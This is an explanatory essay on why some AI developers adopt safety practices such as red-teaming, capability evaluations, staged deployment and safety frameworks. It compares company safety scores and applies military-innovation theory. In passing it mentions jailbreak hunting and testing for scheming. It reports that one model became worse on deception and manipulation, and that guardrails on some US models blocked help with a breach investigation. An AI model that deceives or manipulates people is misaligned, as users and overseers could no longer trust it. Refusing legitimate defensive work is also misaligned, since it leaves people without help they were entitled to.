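# Why some AI developers adopt safety practices and others do not

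## What does it mean for a developer to adopt a safety practice?

AI developers are organizations that train general-purpose AI models, which write text and software, answer questions and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. The same abilities can help someone break into a computer network, and perhaps make a biological weapon. Over the past few years, some developers have built up a set of safety practices, which are repeatable activities or rules for finding, limiting or reporting the dangers of their models. Others have taken up few of them. Scholars who study how new methods spread use "adoption" to mean an organization taking up a practice, and "diffusion" to mean the practice spreading from one organization to the next.

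Developers with similar technology can treat its dangers very differently. In February 2026 the US company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. In June Z.ai, a company in Beijing, released GLM-5.2 with open weights, so anyone can download the model's parameters and run or alter it on their own machines. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation rated GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6. Britain's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on short, self-contained tasks, but matched only the older Opus 4.5 in long simulated attacks on a network.

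The two companies differed far more in what they published about safety. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its technical report on Opus 4.6, covers tests of the model's safeguards, honesty, safety as an agent and handling of users' wellbeing. CAISI noted that Z.ai reported no results for cyber capability, safeguards or resistance to attackers who try to hijack its model while it works. Z.ai also published no safety framework for the model, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

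The Next Web also reports a test by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7, a later Anthropic model, refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. In CAISI's tests, by contrast, GLM-5.2 refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose, though it complied with all ten exploit-writing tasks that lacked one. Someone at Z.ai had evidently given refusals some attention. A developer that reports no test may still have run one, but outsiders cannot learn of it from the developer.

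### The main practices

Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a model to find harmful behavior before others do. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) traces the method to the military, where a red team simulates the adversary to test and improve a plan. In American war games of the Cold War, red stood for the communist side. Computer security adopted the method, and AI developers followed. Red-teaming can find holes but cannot prove that none remain. Before releasing Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic invited outsiders to attack the model's safeguards. In more than 1,000 hours they found no universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards across the board, but the UK institute then made progress toward one in a brief first session.

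A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could seriously help someone cause severe harm, or cause it itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model, describes a trial in which biology PhD graduates used the model to draw up a catastrophic biological scenario. None of them produced a plan without critical flaws, whereas established experts consistently could. Anthropic took this as one sign that the model was below the company's threshold for help with novel weapons. It ran the trial on a version without the usual safeguards because refusals would have hidden the ability it wanted to measure. The terminology is loose, though, and Anthropic classes some of its capability testing as "expert red teaming".

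In outside testing before release, a developer gives people who do not work for it access to a model. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several external groups, including government bodies, to look for dangers such as cyberattack, manipulation and loss of human control. A government body, CAISI, also tested GLM-5.2, but it did so by downloading the published weights, and it issued its report three weeks after the release. That testing was useful to the public, but it does not count as a safety practice adopted by Z.ai.

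A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses severe risks, what thresholds it sets and what it does when a model reaches them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve such frameworks, including OpenAI's. OpenAI sets one biological threshold at the point where a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It commits to holding back a model past that point until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk.

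Staged deployment means releasing a model to a small or vetted group first and widening access as evidence of safety comes in. The clearest recent case is Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic reviewed the model's behavior for 24 hours before it let staff use an early version widely on February 24, 2026. Testing then showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. On April 7 Anthropic announced that it would not release the model generally. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, that could use the model for defensive work. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software got access too. By early June, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, the program had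 grown to roughly 200 partners in more than 15 countries.

On June 9, Anthropic generally released one underlying model in two versions. Fable 5 was open to everyone, with separate AI classifiers that detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities, and redirect them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Fewer than 5% of sessions are redirected. Mythos 5, which lacked the cyber safeguards, was available only to the vetted partners. Days later, a US export-control directive, which CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* covers, led Anthropic to suspend both models temporarily.

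The speed of the public launch invites some suspicion. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that it came less than three months after the company had found no existing safeguards sufficient. Anthropic says it built new safeguards in the meantime and deliberately made them too strict, accepting false alarms so that it could release the model early. That is at least the right kind of answer, because a staged release is supposed to end when the evidence improves. More surprisingly, according to a footnote in the Anthropic card, the company's own safety framework did not require the restriction in April, so a developer can evidently carry out a practice that its written policy does not require.

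### Five steps of adoption

Saying that a developer "has" a practice can mean several things. Everett Rogers, a professor of communication who studied innovations in farming, divided adoption into five stages, which Lin-Greenberg lists in *Emerging Technology + International Security*, the slides for an MIT course. An organization hears of an innovation (knowledge), forms a view of it (persuasion), decides for or against it (decision), puts it to use (implementation), and later keeps it up or drops it (confirmation). Rogers did not have AI developers in mind, but they can stop at any of these stages.

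Few large developers must still be unaware of common safety practices, but a developer can know about a practice without knowing how to carry it out. Ren and colleagues write that red-teaming still lacks clear guidelines and reporting standards, and more than half of the 17 practitioners they interviewed in China had done it for less than a year. A developer may also know about a practice but not foresee when it will be needed. Z.ai wrote on the page for *GLM-5.3*, the successor to GLM-5.2, that the model's cyber capability "developed faster than we expected".

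Other developers know of the practices but are not persuaded by them. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) and complained that the leadership of Mistral, a French developer, consistently downplays the most severe risks and at times dismisses them. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, so its index is not neutral, but the complaint points to Mistral's view of the danger as the obstacle to adoption.

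A developer can be persuaded that safety matters without deciding to adopt any particular practice. The same panel credited Z.ai with some safety research and some processes for responding to incidents, but found no published safety framework at Z.ai, Alibaba or DeepSeek. The panel considered evidence up to June 3, 2026.

A developer can decide to adopt a safety practice without implementing it. Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and four joined later. In December 2025 METR could list only twelve frameworks, so at least eight of these companies had not yet kept the promise. Implementation can also fail less visibly, when a practice exists on paper or as a routine but finds few problems. Ren and colleagues attribute much of the weakness of the red-teaming they heard about to resistance and inertia inside organizations, though their sample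 was small and included university researchers as well as company staff.

Early adopters of a safety practice can later drop it. The Future of Life Institute found that by mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. All four still had safety frameworks, so anyone counting only frameworks would have missed the change.

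Z.ai's next release shows how quickly a developer can move along these steps, and how hard it is to tell when it has adopted a practice. In August 2026, two months after publishing GLM-5.2 with no safety results, the company announced that GLM-5.3 was good enough at hacking to need special handling. It would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work and give selected security partners access in controlled settings, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). This is a limited form of staged deployment. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists subscription and API prices for the model at launch, so the hold seems to have covered the weights but not ordinary paid use. The article contrasts the two-week delay with the lasting registration rules at OpenAI and Anthropic for their most capable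 hacking models. Z.ai conceded that it would lose control over how people use or modify the model once it released the weights. A single two-week hold looks more like a trial than adoption, but if Z.ai also stages the release of its next flagship, it will have adopted the practice.

### What speeds or slows the spread

Rogers also named five attributes of an innovation that affect how readily people adopt it. The first two columns below follow Lin-Greenberg's short explanations. The applications to AI are by analogy, since nobody appears to have published a study that makes them.

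| Attribute | Question about the innovation | Application to a safety practice |
|---|---|---|
| Relative advantage | Is it better than what it replaces? | Red-teaming pays if finding a flaw early costs less than dealing with the damage later. |
| Compatibility | Does it fit the adopter's values, experience and needs? | Staged deployment suits a developer that sells access through its own servers and sits badly with a habit of publishing weights. |
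| Complexity | Is it difficult to use? | An automated quiz on virology is easy to run; a trial with trained biologists is not. |
| Trialability | Can the adopter experiment on a small scale? | A developer can try new safeguards on a weaker model first. |
| Observability | Can others see it? | Rivals can read a safety framework but cannot see how hard its author's testers tried. |

Anthropic used trialability in the Mythos case. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, quotes its plan to try out new safeguards on a less risky Opus model before relying on them for a Mythos-class model. Developers of open-weight models have less opportunity for such trials. As AISI explains, they cannot withdraw a model after release, monitor private copies or stop users from removing the safeguards, so they cannot undo a failed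 experiment. Observability is a problem for all developers, because when a safety practice prevents an attack, there is nothing to show a skeptical rival.

### Why military studies help, and where they may mislead

Armies and navies have often faced a similar choice. They compete with a handful of rivals and watch them closely, but secrecy hides much of what those rivals do. A new way of fighting costs money and disrupts established units and careers, and its value stays uncertain until a war comes. AI developers also compete and keep secrets. Safety practices take staff and time, may give somebody the power to delay a launch, and guard against disasters whose likelihood nobody can measure well. These similarities make theories of military innovation worth trying, especially the political scientist Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, which explains an innovation's spread by the money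 and organizational change it requires.

The analogy between safety practices and military innovations is weakest on who benefits. A weapon chiefly serves its adopter. Lin-Greenberg defines major military innovations as those meant to turn capabilities into power more efficiently, and in Horowitz's theory the first adopter gains an advantage over its rivals for as long as its monopoly lasts. Much of the benefit of a safety practice, however, goes to other people. While Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off the open market, it committed up to $100 million in usage credits to its partners and the other participants. The flaws they fixed were in software that is widely used, including by the customers of Anthropic's competitors. AISI similarly describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare.

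An army has a reason to copy or counter a rival's new weapon, but a developer has no such reason to respond when a competitor holds back a model, and it may even gain some customers. Holding back also benefits the public less when other developers don't do the same. Four months after the restricted release of Mythos Preview, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, against 83.8% for Mythos 5. It scored well below Mythos 5 on ExploitBench, a test of building working attacks, at 54.4% against 78.0%. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports these figures, which are Z.ai's own.

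Safety practices and weapons differ only in degree in how much of the benefit goes to the adopter. Anthropic held its 24-hour internal review partly to keep the model from damaging the company's own infrastructure, a benefit as private as any that a weapon offers. Safeguards can also hinder outsiders. Axios reported that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach after guardrails on US models had stopped those models from helping. Still, Lin-Greenberg calls Horowitz's account a supply-side theory that ignores why states innovate. That omission is tolerable for weapons, because states that fear one another can be presumed to want them, but a large part of explaining why developers adopt safety practices is explaining whether they want them at all.

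## Which developers have adopted which practices?

Three teams have scored AI companies side by side on safety. The Future of Life Institute grades a company's whole safety effort. SaferAI, the nonprofit that tested GLM-5.2, scored the wording of safety frameworks. Researchers from Brown, Harvard and Stanford checked whether companies had kept promises they made to the White House in 2023. All three relied mostly on what companies publish about themselves, so their scores should be read with caution.

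### Nine companies in the 2026 index

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index is the broadest and most recent of the three, and the institute still listed it as the current edition in early December. Staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to June 3, 2026, from company documents, outside benchmarks, news reports and a 35-question survey of the companies. Seven reviewers then gave letter grades in six domains, though not every reviewer graded every domain. The institute averaged the grades within each domain and then across the six domains, using the American scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0. The reviewers applied an absolute standard, so in principle every company could have earned an A.

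The table shows the overall scores from the last two editions and the summer grades in the three domains closest to the practices discussed here.

| Developer | Overall, Winter 2025 | Overall, Summer 2026 | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C- |
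| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 (D-) | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 (D-) | F | D- | D- |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 (F) | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 (F) | F | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F |

Risk assessment covers the tests a company ran on its flagship model, and governance covers its legal structure and its protection of whistleblowers. The remaining domains are current harms, information sharing and existential safety, which means plans for AI that could match or exceed human abilities. (The institute's text once gives OpenAI a C+ overall, but its other grades round down, which makes 2.28 a C.)

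The top three companies score well above the rest. Google DeepMind, in third place, is 0.69 points ahead of Meta, slightly more than the gap between first and third. The three failing companies are American, Chinese and French, so nationality alone does not explain which companies adopt safety practices.

### What a grade stands for

OpenAI and xAI both test their models and have both published a framework, but in the Future of Life Institute's index OpenAI earned a C+ for risk assessment and xAI a D-. The index's appendix compares the companies using one model each, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.1. The index uses xAI's old name. The company is now called SpaceXAI, the name Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks use in *AISN #77* (2026), a Center for AI Safety newsletter.

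OpenAI and xAI both tested what their models know about dangerous biology and chemistry. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.5 included 350 virology questions from the outside group SecureBio and a set of questions on 52 laboratory protocols, on which it compared the model with 12 scientists with doctorates. It then rated the model "High" for biological capability, one step below "Critical". xAI tested Grok 4.1 on general knowledge, failed experiments, scientific papers, gene cloning and chemistry, and compared it with other models, but did not give it a risk rating.

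OpenAI and xAI differed more in their testing for hacking ability. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on 15 simulated network attacks and had it look for flaws in widely used, well-defended software. xAI reported results on two benchmarks. To see whether GPT-5.5 could speed up AI research, OpenAI gave it 41 real bugs from the company's own experiments, while xAI published nothing on the question. xAI tested for deception and manipulation, and reported that Grok 4.1 had become worse on both. The institute found no formal threshold attached to those tests, so the bad result had no stated consequence.

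Before release, OpenAI gave access to GPT-5.5 to SecureBio, Apollo Research (which looked for scheming), the security testers at Irregular, and the American and British government institutes. The longest access lasted two to three weeks, and some testers got a version that refused fewer requests. xAI's report on Grok 4.1 describes no outside testing. OpenAI also offered $25,000 to the first person to find a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer five forbidden biology questions. xAI pays for reports of ordinary security flaws, but its rules exclude reports about the model's behavior.

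OpenAI and xAI differ less in who can stop a release. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, but the company's leadership can override it. xAI's framework names no one with the authority to decide and no group to advise or audit.

A developer can evidently earn a C+ and still leave a lot undone. OpenAI's outside testers finished only after the company had put GPT-5.5 into broad internal use, and OpenAI has the final say over what it publishes about their findings in its system card. It also ran no controlled trial of how much the model helps people do harm. None of the nine companies reported commissioning independent experts to check its own safety evaluations. That may soon change, at least in the United States. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety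 auditors.

Mistral and Z.ai both got an F for risk assessment. The institute found no mention of any dangerous-capability evaluation, outside test or bug bounty for Mistral Large 3. Z.ai had published a hacking score for GLM-5, the model under review, but the institute did not count it because Z.ai presented it as a measure of the model's skill, not its danger. Running a test that rivals use for safety is not a safety practice if the result doesn't affect any of the developer's decisions.

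### Meta's rise and xAI's fall

For the Winter 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute had eight reviewers grade eight companies on 35 indicators, using evidence up to November 8, 2025. The bottom five companies' scores were within 0.19 points of one another. By the following summer, those companies' scores ranged from 0.47 to 1.32. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, while none of the top three companies' scores changed by more than 0.07.

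Meta's rise is based on public evidence. In April 2026 it issued a new version of its framework, which covers loss of control over AI as well as hacking and chemical and biological weapons. It also published a long safety report on its Muse Spark model, in which it concluded that the model would reach the company's "high risk" threshold for chemistry and biology without safeguards, and that safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". Apollo Research, Irregular and several other outside groups took part in the testing. Meta's grades rose in risk assessment, frameworks, governance and information sharing, and fell only in current harms.

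xAI's fall is harder to read. Its framework grade slipped from D+ to D, yet the framework was the same August 2025 document both times. Its governance grade fell from D to F. In between, xAI had declined to answer the institute's survey for the first time since the index began, and 16 of the survey's questions concern whistleblowing, which is a large part of governance. Meta did the reverse, skipping the survey in the winter and answering it in the summer. Some of the exchange of places could therefore be about paperwork.

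The index also changed. Two reviewers left and one joined, and the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use. These additions explain little of xAI's decline, because both were in the current harms category, where xAI already had an F. Meta's new framework and safety report would have counted with or without a survey, so its improvement is better established than xAI's decline. xAI has since released Grok 4.5 and Meta has released Muse Spark 1.1, neither of which the institute has graded yet.

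### Scores for frameworks and for older promises

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) looked only at written policies, but in much more detail. The team, all at SaferAI, scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, most of them adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework could score from 0% (no mention) to 100% on each criterion, and a firm promise scored higher than a phrase like "we may consider". Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing version of every commitment would score 54%.

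Those numbers are very low partly because the team chose an aspirational standard, taken from industries that have had decades to work out their practices, so the differences between companies are more informative than the levels. The scores are also dated, since SaferAI graded Anthropic's policy as it stood in May 2025, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have all issued new versions in 2026. The ranking includes only companies with a framework, so it leaves out those that would be at the bottom. Mistral and Z.ai (under its older name, Zhipu AI) had promised a framework at Seoul but not published it, while Alibaba and DeepSeek had never promised one.

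In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 companies, covering areas such as red-teaming, the security of model weights and public reporting. Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores the companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments, using evidence from their own publications up to December 31, 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, though Apple had joined only five months before the cutoff.

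Eight companies appear in both datasets.

| Developer | Safety framework score | White House commitments score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 33% | 83% |
| Anthropic | 34% | 80% |
| Google (framework by Google DeepMind) | 20% | 77% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 73% |
| Amazon | 18% | 67% |
| Meta | 21% | 67% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 50% |
| Cohere | 8% | 43% |

The other frameworks belong to G42 (24%), xAI (16%), Magic (11%) and Naver (10%). On the White House commitments, IBM scored 53%, Salesforce 50%, and Palantir, Inflection, Stability AI and Scale AI 37% each. Wang and colleagues also list Adobe at 37%, but their averages imply 50%, so the lower figure is probably an error.

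The percentages in the two columns measure different things, so only the companies' rankings are worth comparing. The rankings are similar, with OpenAI and Anthropic at the top and Nvidia and Cohere at the bottom. Meta is the main exception, scoring one point higher than Google DeepMind on frameworks but ten points lower than Google on the White House commitments. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework described concrete threat scenarios and had more detailed plans for monitoring after release, whereas Google DeepMind's relied on discretionary wording. A company can evidently write a comparatively firm framework and still do less to meet the White House commitments.

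### Weak points in the measurements

In all three datasets, a company that tests its models thoroughly but doesn't disclose it looks the same as one that does nothing. Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found insufficient public evidence. Eleven of their 16 companies got zero for protecting model weights, where silence can be good security. The datasets can also overstate what companies do. The Future of Life Institute cannot verify what companies say and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Stelling and colleagues scored at face value a framework in which xAI promised to share evaluation results, even though xAI had released Grok 4 without a model card.

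Some of the points that Wang and colleagues awarded were too easy to earn. Fourteen of the 16 companies received full marks for watermarking, many of them because they make no images or audio to watermark. All 16 earned a point for belonging to the same government-run consortium.

Relying on public documents could be especially unfair to Chinese companies, because their regulators require security assessments before release, and these may not appear in anything the companies publish. But the institute also reviewed Chinese law and found no binding national rule that explicitly addresses risks like biological weapons or loss of control. The missing tests are therefore unlikely to be in anything Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek file with their regulators.

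The institute's survey adds another distortion. The four companies that did not respond, xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, were also the four lowest scorers, and responding is itself one of the 37 indicators. Yet responding does not seem to raise a score much, since Z.ai responded and finished only 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud. Z.ai also stated in its response that it had commissioned no outside testing before release, and an explicit "no" is better evidence than the blanks that the other companies left.

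The findings also depend on which models reviewers assess. The institute's reviewers complained that no company had run a trial measuring how much its flagship model helps people do harm. They assessed Anthropic on Opus 4.7, but the company's trial with biology graduates that spring used Mythos Preview.

Scores of developers' safety practices depend on the reviewers' judgment. In the index, each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator, and the individual grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot recompute the result. The grade for xAI's framework fell by a third of a letter although its text had not changed, which gives a rough idea of how much a grade can vary without any change to the framework. Yes-or-no scoring reduces this problem only somewhat. The two researchers who scored the White House commitments initially agreed on 363 of 480 decisions (76%) and settled the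 rest by discussion with their co-authors.

The overall index score also covers things other than safety practices. xAI's F in current harms is due in large part to reports that people used Grok to make sexual images, including of minors. Those harms may well reflect missing safeguards, but they do not measure how many safety practices xAI has adopted. A rough average of only the three domains in the first table puts xAI fifth, ahead of Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, though the order of those three is not reliable enough to support a theory.

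The graders have views and ties of their own. The institute gives credit to companies that endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, at least until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A developer could run excellent tests and still reject that statement. But if every indicator in a domain counted equally, this one would make up only a sixtieth of the overall score. SaferAI helped G42 write the framework that came third in SaferAI's own ranking, a tie that Stelling and colleagues disclose. Leaving G42 out does not change the order of the others. A bigger problem is that the institute's reviewers used SaferAI's indicators and evidence to grade frameworks, so agreement between the two about frameworks is not independent confirmation.

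Testing models directly avoids the problem of disclosure. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (FAR.AI, 2026) announced a public ranking that shows a hundredfold difference between the safeguards of leading models. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a separate tracker of how models behave as autonomous agents, which also shows large differences, with open-weight models doing worst. So developers differ in what their models do as well as in what they publish, but the two are only loosely related. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got an F in the index's risk assessment domain, but a C- in its current-harms domain, which includes safety benchmarks. That was just below the C that OpenAI and Google DeepMind got for current harms.

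Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic take the top two places in all three datasets, which use different criteria and evidence from 2023 to mid-2026. Part of their lead may come from publishing consistently, but reporting a model's dangers is itself a safety practice. The 2.33-point gap between Anthropic and Mistral is also far too large to be explained by a skipped survey or a strict reviewer.

Other parts of the record don't depend on a grader's judgment. By the index's cutoff date, the top four companies and xAI had published safety frameworks, and the other four had not. None of the nine had reported an independent review of its safety evaluations, so a theory of adoption has to explain why even the leaders omit some practices.

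## How does adoption-capacity theory explain the spread of military innovations?

Armed forces have adopted new ways of fighting about as unevenly as AI developers have adopted safety practices. Later research found much more variation than the international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz implied when he suggested that states quickly copy one another's military technology. Horowitz developed adoption-capacity theory to explain this variation, most fully in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). In this theory, an adopter needs enough money to buy or build the technology, and an organization that can change its recruiting, training and operations to use it.

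### New weapons and new ways of fighting

The theory covers major military innovations, which are large changes in how leading militaries fight. A new machine alone does not count as one. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, gives the example of the Battle of France in 1940. Both sides had tanks, trucks, radios and airplanes, but Germany's edge came from blitzkrieg, a way of using them together. Railroads, rifles and the telegraph were likewise available across Europe in the mid-19th century, but the Prussian army first worked out how to combine them to move and concentrate its forces quickly.

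In that article, Horowitz compared AI to electricity or the combustion engine, which have many uses. Armies had not yet reorganized around AI, so he did not count it as a military innovation, and he thought his theory needed adapting before anyone applied it to AI. Safety practices fit the theory better than AI does, because a practice like staged deployment is a way of working and needs little new hardware.

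Other states can only respond to an innovation once they understand what it can do. Horowitz calls this moment the demonstration point. For nuclear weapons it was the bombing of Hiroshima, according to the Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review* of his book. For suicide bombing he chose the attacks in Lebanon in the early 1980s, especially the 1983 bombing of the US Marine barracks in Beirut. Earlier suicide attacks, including those by Japan's kamikaze pilots, don't seem to have inspired the later groups.

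### The cost in money

Financial intensity is the amount of money and other resources an adopter has to mobilize. It depends mainly on the cost of each unit of hardware, and also on whether the technology has civilian uses. In the 19th century, railroads let armies move and mass troops faster than ever before. But companies were already building dense networks to ship goods, so no country could keep a lead in railroads for long. Stealth aircraft, by contrast, are expensive and complex and have no civilian market, so few countries have copied them.

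Horowitz hypothesizes that the greater an innovation's financial intensity, the more slowly it spreads and the less likely any given state is to try to adopt it. The cost can also fall over time. In a review also titled *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Chavez argues that a nuclear weapons program becomes cheaper as information spreads and more scientists gain nuclear experience, so states that once could not afford a program can start one.

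### The cost in organizational change

The second hypothesis is that the more organizational capital an innovation requires, the more slowly it spreads and the fewer states attempt it. Organizational capital is an organization's ability to change how it works, and it is much harder to measure than money. Horowitz took the idea from research on companies. Rebecca Henderson, who studied semiconductor equipment makers, and Clayton Christensen, who studied disk drive makers, both found that established firms handled gradual improvements well but often failed when a new product required them to work differently. The firms' expertise in the old way of working blinded them to the new one, and their bureaucracies resisted it.

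Horowitz uses three measures of organizational capital. One is how broadly an organization defines its critical task, meaning what its members think they are there to do. An organization runs into trouble when its members confuse the goal with their usual method of reaching it. The US Army in Vietnam was so attached to overwhelming firepower that it sent units on search-and-destroy missions and measured success by counting bodies, which made it harder to learn how to fight an insurgency. The US Marine Corps defines its objectives more broadly than the Army, so the theory predicts that it would adapt more easily. Horowitz assesses how broadly a military defines its critical task from its internal documents.

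Another gauge is experimentation, which Horowitz measures by how much of its budget a military devotes to research and trials of disruptive ideas. An organization that already experiments can learn what a change would involve before committing to it. Lin-Greenberg illustrates this with Skunk Works, the aircraft maker Lockheed's separate unit for advanced projects, and adds that organizations experiment more when the technology is cheap. So the theory's two variables are not fully independent, since a high price also limits how much an organization can learn by experimenting.

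The last gauge is an organization's age, and Horowitz borrows the reasoning from the economist Mancur Olson. As an organization gets older, it builds a command structure around its existing operations, and more people gain the power to block change. Many of them owe their rank to skill at the old method and would lose standing if a new one replaced it. For a national military, Horowitz counts age from the last change of regime or the country's last defeat in a major war, because either can break up the old hierarchy.

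Of the three, age has the weakest link to what it is supposed to measure. The *Book Review* points out that an organization may have reached old age because it adapted well. Age does not directly measure rigidity, whereas a narrow critical task is itself a form of rigidity.

The theory also has to avoid circular reasoning. If the only sign that a navy had enough organizational capital is that it adopted the innovation, then organizational capital explains nothing. Horowitz therefore says it has to be measured just before the innovation appears. He estimates how much organizational capital an innovation requires by looking at the organization that used it first, but one organization is thin evidence for a general claim. For example, he concludes that the best age for a group to adopt suicide bombing is low because Hezbollah, the Lebanese group that ran the first suicide bombing campaign, dates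 from 1982 and began bombing the same year.

### What the theory predicts

Combining the two variables gives four types of innovation. The table follows Lin-Greenberg's version.

| | Low financial intensity | High financial intensity |
|---|---|---|
| **Low organizational capital required** | Chemical weapons: fast spread, a short lead for the first user, little lasting effect on the balance of power | Nuclear weapons: medium speed, a fairly short lead, existing powers benefit |
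| **High organizational capital required** | Blitzkrieg and suicide terrorism: medium speed, a longer lead, existing powers are at risk | Carrier warfare: slow spread, a longer lead, a large and lasting effect on the balance of power |

Under adoption-capacity theory, nuclear weapons count as organizationally easy to adopt because even a crude bomb gives its owner enormous power, and using one takes relatively little skill or reorganization.

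In this scheme, nuclear weapons and blitzkrieg spread at similar speeds but help different countries. In CNAS's *Special Abu Muqawama Q&A* (2010), Horowitz said that expensive innovations tend to make the rich richer, while those requiring a lot of organizational change can make a leading military's routines a burden and give newer, more nimble rivals an opening.

Adopting late also has some advantages, because the barriers to adoption are lower by then. In the battleship race before the First World War, for example, Britain's HMS Dreadnought, launched in 1906, was so much better than earlier battleships that it made existing fleets obsolete, including Britain's own. Germany started out behind, but it had no large, outdated fleet to rebuild or abandon, and it was able to gain on Britain.

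Horowitz distinguishes between attempting to adopt an innovation and succeeding. How much an innovation requires affects how many states attempt it, and a state that attempts it succeeds if it has enough money and organizational capital. To predict what a particular state will do, he also considers its geography, the threats it faces, its domestic politics and what it knows about the innovation. The *Book Review* objects that this distinction assumes states have too little foresight, because a government that knows its navy is rigid can decide not to try. That seems right, and it means that some organizations that could not have succeeded will never try, so they won't be counted as failures.

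The categories are also coarse. The same review rates modern submarines and modern fighter jets as medium on both variables. Under the theory, they should spread at about the same rate, but far more countries operate fighter jets than submarines.

### Aircraft carriers

The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918. It was the best in the world at using battleships, and at first it saw the carrier as a way to support them, with planes flying ahead as spotters. The navy kept its existing plan of battle and its ranking of who mattered.

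The American and Japanese navies were still rising and had less invested in the battleship. They came to see the carrier as a mobile airfield whose planes could attack on their own. This change of thinking was difficult because battleships, and admirals comfortable with them, dominated most navies. The change made the carrier far more valuable and transformed naval warfare.

According to the theory, Britain fell behind for organizational reasons. The Royal Navy had tied its critical task to one type of ship, and its senior officers had made their careers on ships of that type. Its success with the old method helped hold it back, as it had for the disk-drive makers. A lack of money does not explain the delay, since Britain had built the first carrier.

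Other navies later had the American and Japanese example to follow, and still struggled. A carrier crew has to launch and recover aircraft while coordinating with other ships, which is very hard to do. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed. China's navy had been working on carrier operations for two decades by 2018, when Horowitz judged that it was only starting to become competent. Chavez describes a gap after the Second World War between the spread of carriers and the spread of carrier warfare. For AI developers, there is a similar gap between having a good virology test and being prepared to delay a launch because of the result.

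How slowly carrier warfare spread depends on what counts as adopting it. The *Book Review* objects that Horowitz's standard is extremely high. He requires a supercarrier with a full group of escorts, so even France's Charles de Gaulle, a somewhat smaller carrier with catapults, does not qualify. The reviewer would prefer a scale on which France almost succeeded. That would be an improvement, but the Soviet attempt would still count as a failure, and it would still be true that the navy that invented the carrier fell behind two others that had less to unlearn.

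### Ways to respond without adopting

Instead of copying a rival's innovation, a state can look for a way to counter it, ally with a country that has it, or stay neutral. Horowitz had already listed these options in his dissertation, also titled *The diffusion of military power*.

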